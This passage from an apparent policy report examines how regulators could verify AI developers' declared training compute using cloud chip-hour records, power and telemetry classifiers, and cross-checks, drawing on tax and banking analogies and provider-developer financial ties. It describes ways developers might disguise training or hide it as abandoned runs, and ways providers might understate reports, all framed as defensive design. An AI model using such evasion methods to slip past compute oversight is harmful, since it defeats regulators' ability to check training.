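| The same, but the chips were idle for 10 of the 90 days | 2.1–3.1 × 10^26 |
| The same as the second row, but half the chips did other work | 1.2–1.7 × 10^26 |
| The same as the second row, but with 8-bit numbers and twice the peak speed | 4.7–7.0 × 10^26 |

The second and last rows differ by a factor of two, so to get a useful estimate, a provider should probably ask the customer about number format before it spends money on finer measurements. Without asking, it can still use the number of chips, the hours and the fastest format to calculate the most computation the customer could have done on those machines.

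### Telling training from other work

A customer whose total computing use is below a reporting threshold cannot have trained a model above that threshold on the provider's chips, so the provider doesn't need to know what most customers were doing. It needs to distinguish training from other uses only for the few customers with very large totals, because 100,000 chips that could train a large model could instead spend three months serving a popular chatbot.

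Heim and colleagues proposed that a provider first narrow its customers by scale. It would list the few hardware configurations on which a customer could efficiently train a leading model, and look only at customers who use them. It would run sample workloads on those machines to learn what such workloads look like in its measurements. It would then ask these large customers to declare what they were doing, compare their declarations with the measurements, and follow up where the two disagreed or the result was unclear.

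The evidence available in 2024 was encouraging but limited. Classifiers trained on a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs from a Massachusetts Institute of Technology computing cluster reached 95% accuracy in distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures. Heim and colleagues warned that researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, on only a few hardware configurations, and that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

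Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, have since tested the harder problem of separating training from inference. Once a second, they read nine counters built into Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models, on machines with up to eight chips. The runs included training, inference and other heavy uses such as physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. Their classifier correctly identified whether a chip was training 98.2% of the time. One reason it works is that training on a given amount of text takes about three times as many operations as merely processing it, so it uses more energy.

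The classifier wrongly labelled about 3% of the non-training samples as training. At a similar rate per job, a provider that screened 10,000 ordinary jobs would get about 300 false alarms. Screening only customers with thousands of linked chips would leave few enough for staff to check by asking the customers. The provider can also set the classifier to raise fewer alarms, but it would then miss more training.

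Rahman and Tajdari also tried to fool the classifier by disguising training as something else. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguises when it had not seen them before, but it detected at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips.

Their result depends on the counters being genuine. A customer on rented virtual machines doesn't control the software underneath, so it can change its workload but not the readings. A customer that runs the whole machine could forge the readings or replay old ones. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) therefore measured the chip from outside, with a probe clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI computing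 with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. The clearest sign of training was a dip in current when the chip updated the model's parameters, because memory speed limits how much arithmetic the chip can do in that step.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four disguises. When they trained the classifier on three of them, it detected the fourth at least 99% of the time, with one exception. It missed the disguise that mixed small amounts of training into inference in 12–52% of cases, until they added a rule that looks for the dip in current. The disguises also cut training speed by 28–69%.

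Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded only the work the operator had declared, then flagged anything that looked different. This would suit a provider that already asks customers for declarations. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples of undeclared training, and it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, the method could miss later training, with no sign that anything was wrong, if the operator secretly trained a model while the inspector was making the initial recording.

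At a rate of one false alarm every 8.8 hours per chip, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A provider would have to combine readings from many chips, which ought to help, since a large run involves thousands of them doing the same thing at once. None of these three studies measured more than eight chips together, and Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters, so nobody has yet measured how well the methods work on the clusters used for large runs.

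A landlord with no access to the machines could look for signs of training in the building's power use. During training, the chips alternate about once a second between computing, when they draw more power, and exchanging results, when they draw less. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in the power use of a whole facility. When the operator did nothing to hide training, their method detected at least 96% of runs from five-minute samples, with a 1% rate of false alarms. The strongest disguise they found hid training in up to 73% of samples, but over a full day the method still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, that disguise nearly doubled the compute needed for the same result in some cases and more than tripled it in others.

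The meter has to take at least two readings a second. A billing meter that records a total every few minutes would average out the rhythm. The study used simulated data, and other equipment with a similar cycle would also set off the alarm. The results suggest that a landlord could detect training with a modest extra meter, but this still needs testing in a real building.

### Reinforcement learning

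All these methods rely on differences between training and inference, and reinforcement learning mixes the two. The model first attempts a problem, such as a mathematics question, many times, producing its answers word by word as it would for a user. A program or another model then scores the answers before the chips update the parameters. Much of the work in each round is therefore inference. A developer may use separate groups of servers, one producing answers around the clock and the other updating the model.

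During a training run, some chips may produce answers while others update the model's parameters. Someone measuring the chips that produce answers would correctly find that they were doing inference, but the Commission's counting rule would still include their work in the training run. Developers may leave out the compute used to train a separate model that scores the answers. Suppose 80,000 of 100,000 chips produced answers and 20,000 updated the parameters. If the provider counted only the chips that its classifier labelled as training, its estimate would fall from 2.3–3.5 × 10^26 operations to 0.5–0.7 × 10^26, below the American thresholds. The first range would probably be too high, because chips that write answers word by word spend more time waiting for memory than chips in pre-training.

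Disguised training was hardest to detect when researchers mixed a little of it into a lot of inference. An honest developer using reinforcement learning produces a similar mixture, so a classifier could struggle with that too. The studies mainly tested ordinary training and fine-tuning, and their accuracy figures may not apply to reinforcement learning. The review *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference "may cease to be a reliable governance boundary" as developers put more compute into fine-tuning and inference.

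Network traffic might help a provider tell reinforcement learning from public use. A server that answers the public sends its output to the internet, while one that generates answers for reinforcement learning sends them to other servers in the cluster. The reinforcement learning server also has to load new parameters after every update or every few updates, whereas a public chatbot may use the same ones for weeks. A provider could look for these regular bulk transfers without reading their contents. But a developer that tests its models internally, or generates text to train a different model, would also keep most of the output inside the cluster. Reporting the customer's total compute, along with the apparent split between training and inference, would therefore be safer than reporting only the compute that looks like training.

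## Matching the provider's report with the developer's declaration

A cloud provider can count the chips a customer rented and the hours it paid for. A developer declares the number of operations that went into one model. To check the declaration, an authority has to match customers to developers and rentals to training runs, work out how much computing each run could have used, and decide how large a difference to question. Inspectors under the chemical weapons and nuclear treaties face a similar task when they compare what two countries declare about the same shipment. Neither the European Commission nor any US authority receives both the provider's report and the developer's declaration for AI training, so the procedure is still only a design.

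### Linking companies and dates

The company that signs a cloud contract is often not the one that publishes the model. Suppose Aubrac AI, the fictional French laboratory, releases its models from Lyon but buys compute through an Irish subsidiary called Lough Compute. An official who searched the cloud reports for "Aubrac" would find nothing. Names also change after mergers, and companies spell them differently from form to form. The provider's report and the developer's declaration therefore both need an identifier that stays the same, such as a company registration number. Egan and Heim's list of details that providers might collect includes such an identifier, for example a tax number.

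The official also needs a way to connect the subsidiary's identifier to the parent. The provider could report the customer's ultimate owner, but a widely held company may not have one. It would be simpler for the developer to list every affiliate that buys compute on its behalf. The official could then compare the group's total rentals with the total compute declared for its models, because rentals and models may not match one to one.

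A run's dates must fall within the period when the customer had the chips, and its length limits how much computing it could have used. Suppose Aubrac now rents 100,000 chips for 90 days, enough for at most 7.8 × 10^26 operations. If Aubrac declares a run of 3 × 10^26 operations over the whole period, the chips must have averaged 39% of their peak speed, within the usual range of 30–50% for a large run. If Aubrac says the same run took only 60 days, they must have averaged 58%, which is above that range. Aubrac may have used a faster number format or additional chips elsewhere, or it may have given the wrong dates.

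Under existing deadlines, both documents would arrive too early for this comparison. Providers would often have reported before training started under the 2024 proposed rule. A developer's notice to the Commission can be due soon after training starts, since Aubrac's cluster would pass 10^25 operations in a little over three days at 35% of peak speed. Both documents would therefore contain forecasts, and two companies that planned a run together will naturally forecast the same number. The authority would need final figures from both companies after the run.

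### What both forms would have to ask

The 2024 proposed rule and today's declarations have few useful fields in common.

| Information | Cloud report under the 2024 proposed rule | European notification | New York disclosure statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Names, address, country of incorporation and owners, but no registration number | The developer | Company, offices, principal owners and contacts |
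| Operations | Provider's estimate | Information showing that the model meets the threshold | No |
| Chip-hours | No | Only if the developer includes them in its calculation | No |
| Run dates | Expected start and end | Not specified in the Act's notification article | No |
| Data centre | No | Not specified in the Act's notification article | No |

The most important omission is chip-hours. A chip-hour is one chip rented for one hour, so Aubrac's rental comes to 216 million chip-hours. The provider takes this figure from its billing system and the developer can take it from its invoices, and neither has to assume anything about how fast the chips ran. Both sides have to estimate the number of operations. If the form asks only for operations, a provider that does not measure its customers' chips may ask the customer for the number, and the authority would then receive the developer's figure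 twice.

The proposed rule would have required providers to report the places "from which the training request originates", which would give the location of the customer's staff, not of the chips. The data centre's address would help an official tell whether two contracts concern the same cluster. If a developer said it had trained a model at two sites and only one provider had reported, the official would also know that a report was missing.

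The new fields would take little work to fill in. A provider already needs to know the number of chips, the hours and the site to run its business. A developer may have more work, because it must assign the hours to particular models, but it needs much of the same information to document its estimate to the Commission.

### Comparing the quantities

With chip-hours on both forms, the official can ask the developer to account for the whole rental:

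billed chip-hours = training counted in the declaration + other development work + service to users + idle time

The developer's declared total should match the provider's figure to within perhaps 5%, since both companies have the same invoices. Small differences could come from credits for broken servers or billing periods that don't coincide with the training run.

Operations need a much wider tolerance. At 30–45% of peak speed, the whole cluster would perform between 2.3 and 3.5 × 10^26 operations. With the Commission's 30% margin, an honest declaration could range from about 1.6 to 4.5 × 10^26, so a tolerance wide enough to accept every honest declaration would accept two that differed by a factor of almost three. Officials could reduce the range by asking which number format the developer used and what average speed it measured.

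A declared 3 × 10^26 operations would fit within the rental but leave little computing time for anything else. Even at 45% of peak speed, the run would take 185 million chip-hours, or 86% of the rental. An official could accept this if Aubrac had run its experiments on other machines, and might check by asking where it ran them.

Suppose that Aubrac declares only 0.9 × 10^26. If the run had occupied the whole cluster for the whole period, the chips would have averaged about 12% of peak speed. A developer that paid $432 million for the rental, at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, is unlikely to have accepted that. The declared total is also just below the American thresholds, so the official has good reason to ask about it.

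There may be an innocent explanation. At 35% of peak speed, a run of 0.9 × 10^26 operations takes about 71 million chip-hours, a third of the rental. The whole rental would then be about three times the declared training, within the range of two to four times that Egan and Heim roughly estimated for development as a whole. So a figure of 12% does not by itself indicate a false declaration.

Aubrac might reply with a breakdown like this one:

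| Use of the chips | Million chip-hours | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training counted in the declaration | 71 | Job logs, and long periods of steady power use |
| Abandoned runs and experiments | 60 | Job logs |
| Answering users' requests | 55 | Traffic to and from the internet |
| Idle time, tests and repairs | 30 | Low power use and the provider's repair records |
| Total | 216 | The provider's bill |

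The provider could confirm the total and, if it had kept network and power data, say whether the last two uses look about right. But some of the 55 million chip-hours might have been used for reinforcement learning or to generate synthetic training data, which count towards the model, so the official would need to ask who received the output.

The abandoned runs, which a developer may leave out of its declaration, are the hardest part to check. At 35% of peak speed, 60 million chip-hours is about 0.76 × 10^26 operations. If Aubrac had continued training from one of these runs, the correct figure for its model could be as high as 1.7 × 10^26, well above the American thresholds. The provider cannot tell a large failed run from a large successful one, so the official would have to examine Aubrac's logs and perhaps its saved copies of the parameters.

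An official should reserve such a detailed inquiry for differences that could change the developer's legal duties. If Aubrac declares 3 × 10^26 and the provider estimates 2.5 × 10^26, the model is above every threshold either way.

### What the provider's record establishes

An authority can use an accurate record of chip-hours to calculate the most computing the customer could have done on the provider's machines. If Aubrac declared 2 × 10^27 operations, more than its rented chips could perform even with 8-bit numbers, it must have used other chips as well or made a mistake. The record doesn't set a minimum for training, because the customer may not have trained anything.

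The upper limit is most useful for clearing customers. On chips like Aubrac's, a run of 10^26 operations takes at least 14 million chip-hours, even with 8-bit numbers. A customer that bought fewer could not have trained a model above that threshold using that provider alone. Egan and Heim expected most customers to use far less compute than the threshold or far more. If so, few cases would be borderline, and the authority would have a short list of customers to compare with its declarations.

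The other conclusion is that a very large customer exists. Testing declared figures can't catch a developer that never notified the Commission, because it declared none. But an official with a list of everyone who rented more than 14 million chip-hours would see that one of them had filed nothing. The official would still not know whether that customer had to file, because it may have run a chatbot, simulated the weather, resold the chip time, or trained a model that it does not offer in the European Union.

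### How far each finding should move an authority

When the two figures agree, an authority should have more confidence in the declaration, but how much more depends on where the provider got its figure. Suppose an authority has 2,000 declarations, of which 200 are understated. These numbers are invented, and an actual authority would have far fewer declarations. When the provider works out its own figure, that figure agrees with 90% of the honest declarations and differs from the other 10% for innocent reasons, such as a lot of experimenting. It differs from 80% of the understated declarations and agrees with the other 20%.

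Suppose instead that providers copy the customer's figure in three cases out of four, equally often for honest and dishonest customers. All the copied figures will agree with the declaration.

| Result | Provider always works out its own figure | Provider copies the customer's figure in three cases out of four |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations that agree | 1,660 | 1,915 |
| Understated declarations among them | 40 (2%) | 160 (8%) |
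| Declarations that differ | 340 | 85 |
| Understated declarations among them | 160 (47%) | 40 (47%) |

Before any comparison, each declaration has a 10% chance of being understated. If providers' figures are independent, agreement with the declaration lowers that chance to 2%. If the figures are mostly copied from the developer, agreement lowers it only to 8%, so the official learns very little. If every provider copied, the chance would stay at 10%.

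A discrepancy is equally informative with or without copying. About half of the declarations that differ are understated, because a provider whose figure differs from the customer's has evidently not copied it. Copying makes discrepancies rarer, so the authority finds 40 of the understated declarations instead of 160. If providers copied mainly for customers that understated, a discrepancy would more often come from an honest developer and would be weaker evidence of a false declaration.

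A discrepancy that indicates a 47% chance of dishonesty justifies a request for the breakdown but not a fine, because more than half of the developers concerned would be honest. The authority could also learn from the developers' answers how much compute they normally use for experiments, which would help it set a better tolerance next time.

When a declaration is missing, it is useful to compare what the authority learns from the cloud reports with what it knew before. Suppose that 20 customers rent clusters as large as Aubrac's in a year. Fourteen train models that they must declare, but one of the 14 fails to do so. The other six customers run finished models or do work that needs no declaration. The authority would find seven large customers with no declaration, one of which had broken the law. One in seven is a weaker suspicion than 47%, but without the cloud reports the authority might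 not have known that this company had a model. It could question all seven in an afternoon.

### Evidence from income tax

For decades, tax authorities have compared people's tax returns with reports from employers, banks and customers, and economists have studied how taxpayers respond. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analyses an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. Officials thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

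The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party had reported, and substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. Overall evasion was modest because third parties report most Danish income. Earlier audits and threatening letters led people to declare more of the income that only they reported, but had no effect on third-party-reported income, presumably because there was hardly anything left to correct. The experiment randomised the audits and the letters but not the third-party reporting, so part of the difference in evasion could come from differences between groups such as employees and the self-employed.

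The IRS, the US tax authority, has also consistently found that people comply more when a third party reports their income, and more still when the payer also withholds tax from it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the IRS estimated that Americans underreported $167 billion of tax in 2021 on income with little or no third-party reporting, such as rents, royalties and the profits of farms and one-person businesses. The estimate for income with both substantial reporting and withholding, such as wages, was $9 billion. Americans earn far more from wages than from the first category, so the rates of misreporting must differ by even more than these sums do.

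The following year's projections show the same pattern. *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*, an analysis by the budget policy group CRFB, puts the tax lost to individuals' underreporting at $381 billion, of which $179 billion (47%) came from income with little or no third-party reporting. The IRS projects these amounts from earlier tax years because it does not audit enough people every year to measure them directly.

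Withholding has a rough equivalent in cloud computing. A provider could refuse to start a very large rental until the customer showed a receipt for its declaration, or stop a rental that reached the threshold without one. The developer would then have to file to train its model. This would make a missing declaration much less likely, though it would not make the declared figure accurate.

Wages are easier to check than training compute because the employer and the employee report the same amount, whereas a cloud provider reports a developer's total use and the developer declares the part that went into a model. Company profits are a closer parallel, since a tax office may learn a firm's sales from its customers but has to rely on the firm for many of its costs.

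*Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studies what happened when Ecuador began to check company tax returns in this way. The tax authority totalled what other firms said they had bought from each company, and added data from credit card companies, banks and customs. In 24% of filings, the company had reported less revenue than these sources showed. In 2011 and 2012, the authority sent almost 8,000 notices about returns for 2008 to 2010, asking firms to file a corrected return within ten business days.

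Only 10–20% of the notified firms responded. Some never received the notice, but most of the others ignored it, and legal constraints made it hard for the authority to prosecute them. The firms that responded raised their reported revenue by 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy when the notice stated the amount, but by only 36 cents when it didn't. Over a third of the responding firms that knew the authority's figure matched it exactly.

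These firms also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every dollar of added revenue, so their taxable profit hardly changed. They most often increased "Other Administrative Costs", which the authority could not check against anyone else's records. Carrillo and colleagues considered honest corrections an unlikely explanation. Over half of the notices concerned discrepancies of more than $50,000, and 28% of the notified firms had originally reported no revenue at all. The notices arrived long after the transactions, so the firms had changed only what they reported.

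In Aubrac's breakdown, the billed chip-hours correspond to revenue, the abandoned runs and experiments to costs, and the declared training to profit. Once Aubrac knows that its provider reports chip-hours, it has every reason to state the total correctly, so a dishonest developer would instead move training into the "abandoned runs" line. Withholding the provider's total, as Ecuador in effect did when its first notices left out the amount, would not test Aubrac's honesty, because Aubrac has the invoices. An official would do better to ask for evidence of the excluded work and to limit what a developer may leave unexplained, perhaps to 10% of the rental.

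### A market with few sellers and few buyers

Officials in Ecuador had to choose about 8,000 of almost 200,000 returns. An authority that checked only the largest training runs might have a few dozen cases a year, so it could study every breakdown and talk to the engineers. That would make up for much of the weakness of the provider's record, since the hardest questions concern information that only the developer has.

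The small number of cases would also make the tolerance harder to set. A tax office can learn from thousands of restaurants how much a restaurant normally spends on ingredients, and question the one that claims twice as much. An AI authority would have only a few developers to compare, and their methods change quickly. A developer that spent four times as much on experiments as on the final run might be hiding training or trying something new. The authority would learn what is normal only by keeping the breakdowns from earlier years.

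Tax reporting also works partly because whoever files the report has little to gain from a false figure. A large employer reports on thousands of employees and could falsify those reports only if its payroll staff kept quiet. A cloud provider may get a large part of its sales from one customer, and a handful of people on each side could agree on what to report. The provider's and developer's figures are therefore less certain to be independent than the two figures in the Danish case.

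A developer that rents 100,000 chips is less likely to go silent as the Ecuadorian firms did, because it cannot easily disappear. But it still needs a reason to answer fully. New York's daily penalty for uncorrected false information would come to $365,000 after a year, less than a thousandth of what Aubrac paid for its chips. The European fines, which rise with a company's turnover, would give it a much stronger reason.

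## How independent cloud providers are from AI developers

A provider's report is a useful check only if the provider would send the authority a figure its customer disliked. The largest cloud companies own stakes in the leading AI developers, sell those developers' models and expect much of their future revenue to come from them.

### Shares, loans and order books

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, spent 2024 studying Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships that Amazon and Google each have with Anthropic. It used its legal powers to obtain unpublished information from all five companies. According to its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), the providers had significant equity in the developers and rights to some of their revenue. The developers had to spend a large portion of the money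 they received on their investor's cloud services, which FTC staff called "circular spending". By then, Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

The sums are now much larger. Microsoft earned $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI between July and September 2026, almost 11% of its revenue, and owned 24% of the company, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). In October 2025, OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. By January 2026, OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of commercial orders, according to The Decoder's *Nearly half of Microsoft's commercial contract backlog is tied to OpenAI*.

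Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic by October 2026 and Google about $23 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). In return, Anthropic had promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and $114.5 billion with Google by 2033, whether or not it used the capacity. It had also promised $44.9 billion to Microsoft.

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* put Amazon's stake after the listing at 14.7% and Google's at 13.7%. These shares carry no votes, so neither company can direct Anthropic as a shareholder, but both gain when its value rises. Amazon has 1.92 billion shares, according to Clubic's *Google et Amazon vont détenir près d'un tiers d'Anthropic*, which were worth about $159 billion at the issue price of $83 given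 in The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

Oracle and CoreWeave depend on AI developers mainly for future orders. Oracle (2026) reported $638 billion of contracted future revenue in June, more than nine times its revenue for the year, and attributed most of the growth over the previous two quarters to large AI contracts. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI alone would buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle. But no customer accounted for 10% or more of Oracle's revenue in the year to May 2026, according to Medici List's *ORACLE CORP*, an unofficial summary of Oracle's accounts.

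CoreWeave is more exposed to losing a large customer. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. Its order backlog of $132.5 billion is about ten times the revenue it expects for 2026, and it owes $46.9 billion, according to CNA's *CoreWeave raises revenue forecast as AI demand defies growing doubts* (2026). CoreWeave (2026) reported interest costs of $846 million for the third quarter, four times its operating income. Because it borrows against its customers' contracts, losing a large customer could also make it harder to raise money.

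The shortage of AI chips gives CoreWeave some protection from pressure by its customers for now. Its chief executive told analysts that it could sell all its capacity to waiting buyers, and the company reported that rents for some older chips had risen by 30–50% in a quarter, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). A customer that threatens to leave has little leverage while others are waiting for CoreWeave's chips, but it would have much more if demand fell.

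Chip makers have invested in both cloud providers and AI developers. Nvidia has backed CoreWeave and, according to Clubic, agreed to put $10 billion into Anthropic alongside the listing. AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC also took part. An authority that doubted a provider's chip count would naturally turn to the chip makers' sales records, but chip makers also benefit when the developers do well.

Broadcom also backs the debt of companies that exist to buy chips and rent them to Anthropic. Hindustan Times reported two such deals, for $35 billion and $63 billion. Such a company is in a sense Anthropic's compute provider, but it probably has few engineers and knows little about what the chips are used for. A reporting rule would have to specify whether the duty to report falls on the owner of the chips or on whoever operates the data centre.

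### Providers that compete with their customers

Microsoft, Amazon and Google all develop their own AI models, according to the FTC. They also sell Anthropic's Claude to their cloud customers. These sales brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Clubic. Reuters calculated that the cloud companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar of these sales in 2025 (*Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners*, 2026). Anthropic warned investors that its reliance on a few partners "creates complex dynamics that could give rise to conflicts of interest".

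Anthropic also reportedly rents compute from xAI, a direct rival that develops the Grok models. *Anthropic's S-1*, an article by Augment on a site for investors, put the contract at $1.25 billion a month.

Amazon and Google have little reason to exaggerate Anthropic's training runs to get it into trouble with a regulator while each owns about a seventh of it. A provider could, in theory, do this to a rival, but the developer could disprove the figure with its invoices. A more practical problem is that developers don't want competitors to learn how they work. FTC staff found that the partnerships already gave providers sensitive information about the developers' models, finances and customers, which the providers might use to improve competing products. A cloud report that included job logs or experiment details would give them more. The developer should therefore send those details directly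 to the authority, and the provider should report only what it knows from running the machines.

The partnerships may also let the two companies place engineers in each other's offices. A provider with engineers at the developer can hardly claim that it didn't know about a training run, but it may be more inclined to accept the developer's estimate of the run's size. If the provider copied that estimate, the authority would learn very little from the two figures agreeing.

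### What a false report would involve

Commercial ties may matter little if billing records are hard to falsify. Suppose the fictional Aubrac AI asks its provider to report 108 million chip-hours instead of 216 million. The provider has already billed Aubrac $432 million for the full 216 million. That figure also matches the provider's metering data, capacity plans and electricity use, as well as Aubrac's own accounts. Engineers, billing clerks and sales staff at both companies know roughly how big the cluster was. If the provider is publicly listed, its executives certify its accounts and outside auditors examine them. Any lender that financed the chips against Aubrac's contract will want to know that the chips exist. Many people would therefore have to lie or keep quiet, and the main benefit would be less regulatory paperwork for Aubrac.

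Aubrac would also gain nothing by moving to another provider that had to file the same report. It could avoid an accurate report only by finding a provider that was dishonest or that the rule didn't cover, so a rule that covers every large provider greatly weakens its threat to leave.

Financial audits give limited assurance about a provider's customer reports, because auditors check money rather than chip-hours. If the provider halved the hours in its report to the government, the revenue in its accounts would still be correct. Anyone who compared the report with the accounts would calculate a price of $4 an hour instead of $2, but the auditors have no reason to read the report. Aubrac's whole rental would be less than 0.5% of Microsoft's revenue for one quarter, so the auditors might not examine the contract.

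Revenue is also a poor measure of compute. FTC staff found that developers received discounts from their partners. Oracle's AI customers have prepaid for chips or supplied their own, totaling $75 billion. Microsoft did not disclose how its $10 billion from OpenAI was split between cloud services and its share of OpenAI's revenue.

A provider that wanted to help a customer could usually choose a convenient estimate or avoid asking a question instead of falsifying its billing records, and officials would find it hard to prove bad faith.

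| Part of the cloud report | How a provider could favour its customer | How easily an auditor could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and hours | Report fewer than it billed | Easily, from invoices and meter readings |
| Operations | Assume 30% utilisation when 45% is more likely, which lowers the estimate by a third | With difficulty, unless the provider kept measurements |
| Purpose of the rental | Accept the customer's claim that it was running finished models | Sometimes, from network and power data |
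| Whether to report at all | Avoid learning what the customer is doing | With difficulty, mostly from emails and staff |

The last row is a particular problem for a duty that depends on the provider's "knowledge", as in the 2024 proposed rule. The provider's salespeople could stop asking customers about their plans, and its lawyers might advise them to. Officials could treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but they would have to show that it was deliberate.

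Fines do not fully solve this, because the profit from a good customer can continue for years. Suppose Aubrac would leave if its provider reported truthfully, and the provider makes a 30% profit on the rental, or about $130 million. The 2024 proposed rule would have allowed a civil penalty of twice the value of the transaction, here $864 million. A provider that cared only about money, and kept its profit even if caught, would expect to gain from a false report if it thought the chance of getting caught was below 15%. If the false report also secured four more rentals of the same size, the total profit would be $648 million, and the provider would expect to gain if it thought that chance was below 75%. With seven rentals in all, the profit would exceed the fine.

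Real executives also fear prison and scandal, and Aubrac probably wouldn't leave over a report that every provider had to file. But the calculation suggests that lawmakers should set the penalty in proportion to the value of the whole customer relationship, such as several years of the customer's payments. They should also expect more pressure on providers if governments ever limit the size of training runs. A developer that understates its compute today avoids some assessments and paperwork, but under a limit it could do so to train a model that its competitors could not.

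### The experience of banks

US banks file some reports on their customers based on judgement and others automatically. A bank must file a suspicious activity report when it suspects, for example, that a customer is laundering money. It must file a currency transaction report whenever a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whatever the reason. In fiscal year 2023, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects both, received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports and 20.8 million currency transaction reports from banks and other businesses.

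Officials individually act on only a small share of suspicious activity reports. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, surveyed 19 institutions in 2018 and found that law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4% of their reports. The institute wants lighter reporting duties, and its figure excludes searches of FinCEN's database by investigators who don't contact the bank, so the share they use is probably higher.

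Banks file so many reports partly to protect themselves. A bank that misses a money launderer can face a large fine, but one that reports an innocent customer risks very little, because the law protects it from lawsuits over the report. The economist Előd Takáts argued in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that excessive fines can leave the authorities worse informed, because banks then report so many harmless transactions that officials cannot pick out the important ones.

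Defensive filing would do much less harm in cloud computing because few customers rent enough chips to train a very large model, and a small office could read several hundred unnecessary reports a year. Governments can therefore punish providers for failing to report without worrying much about receiving too many reports.

Failure to report is the bigger risk, and TD Bank is an example. In October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering program, among other charges, and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. According to the Justice Department, it left $18.3 trillion of transactions unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024, about 92% of the total. The bank's internal auditors repeatedly raised concerns about its monitoring, but executives kept the compliance budget flat. Most of the failure came from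 a decision not to monitor transactions, and not monitoring is also the easiest way for a cloud provider to protect a customer.

Banks have millions of customers, few of whom matter much to a bank's profits. CoreWeave or Oracle could lose far more by offending one large AI developer, so banks' record of reporting customers may understate how tempted cloud providers would be to keep quiet.

### Reducing the provider's discretion

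The simplest remedy is to have providers report automatically, as banks do for large cash transactions. A provider would report every customer that used more than a fixed number of chip-hours, adjusted for the speed of the chip. For chips like Aubrac's, the threshold could be 14 million chip-hours, the fewest that could perform 10^26 operations. The provider would not have to decide whether the customer was training a model, and it would have no reason to avoid asking. It could also tell a displeased customer that the report was required.

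The list would include companies that trained no AI models, which seems an acceptable drawback. The rule would also need to define when several accounts count as one customer, or providers would regain some of the discretion it was meant to remove. An automatic duty still needs enforcement. Most banks ignored the cash reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, even though those rules had a fixed threshold.

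Outside audits could supply part of that enforcement. An auditor would compare the chip-hours in a sample of reports with contracts, invoices and meter readings, then visit the data centre to count the machines and check its electricity use. None of this requires access to the customer's code or data. The auditor should also look for large customers that the provider left out, which an audit of the filed reports alone would miss. An auditor whom the provider chooses and pays also has a conflict of interest. At TD Bank, for example, internal warnings went to the executives who controlled the budget. The authority should therefore approve the audit firm and receive its findings directly.

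Employees could reveal what auditors cannot find in the records, such as a manager's instruction not to ask about a customer's plans. California's SB 53 protects some employees of AI developers who report serious risks, but not the staff of cloud providers. The law on money laundering also rewards whistleblowers with 10–30% of the penalties collected in larger cases. A reporting rule for cloud providers could offer a similar reward and bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop employees from contacting the authority.

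The report form could also help officials judge how independent each figure is by asking what share of the customer the provider owns, how much of the provider's revenue comes from that customer, and whether the provider measured each number itself or got it from the customer. Officials could then start by auditing reports in which the provider owns a large stake in the customer and has copied the customer's estimate of operations.

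## Developers that train on their own clusters

Automatic reporting and outside audits can improve a cloud report only if an outside company can file one. Google, Meta and SpaceX train AI models mostly on machines they own, so no cloud provider bills them for using those machines. An authority would have the developer's declaration but no provider's record to compare it with.

### Who owns the machines

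Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers had at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving users. The table gives the median estimates, with 90% intervals, in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. Ownership details come mainly from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) and *FAQ*. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports Anthropic's plan for leased sites.

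| Developer | Compute, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | Whose machines | Who could file a cloud report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 2026: rents, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | Its providers |
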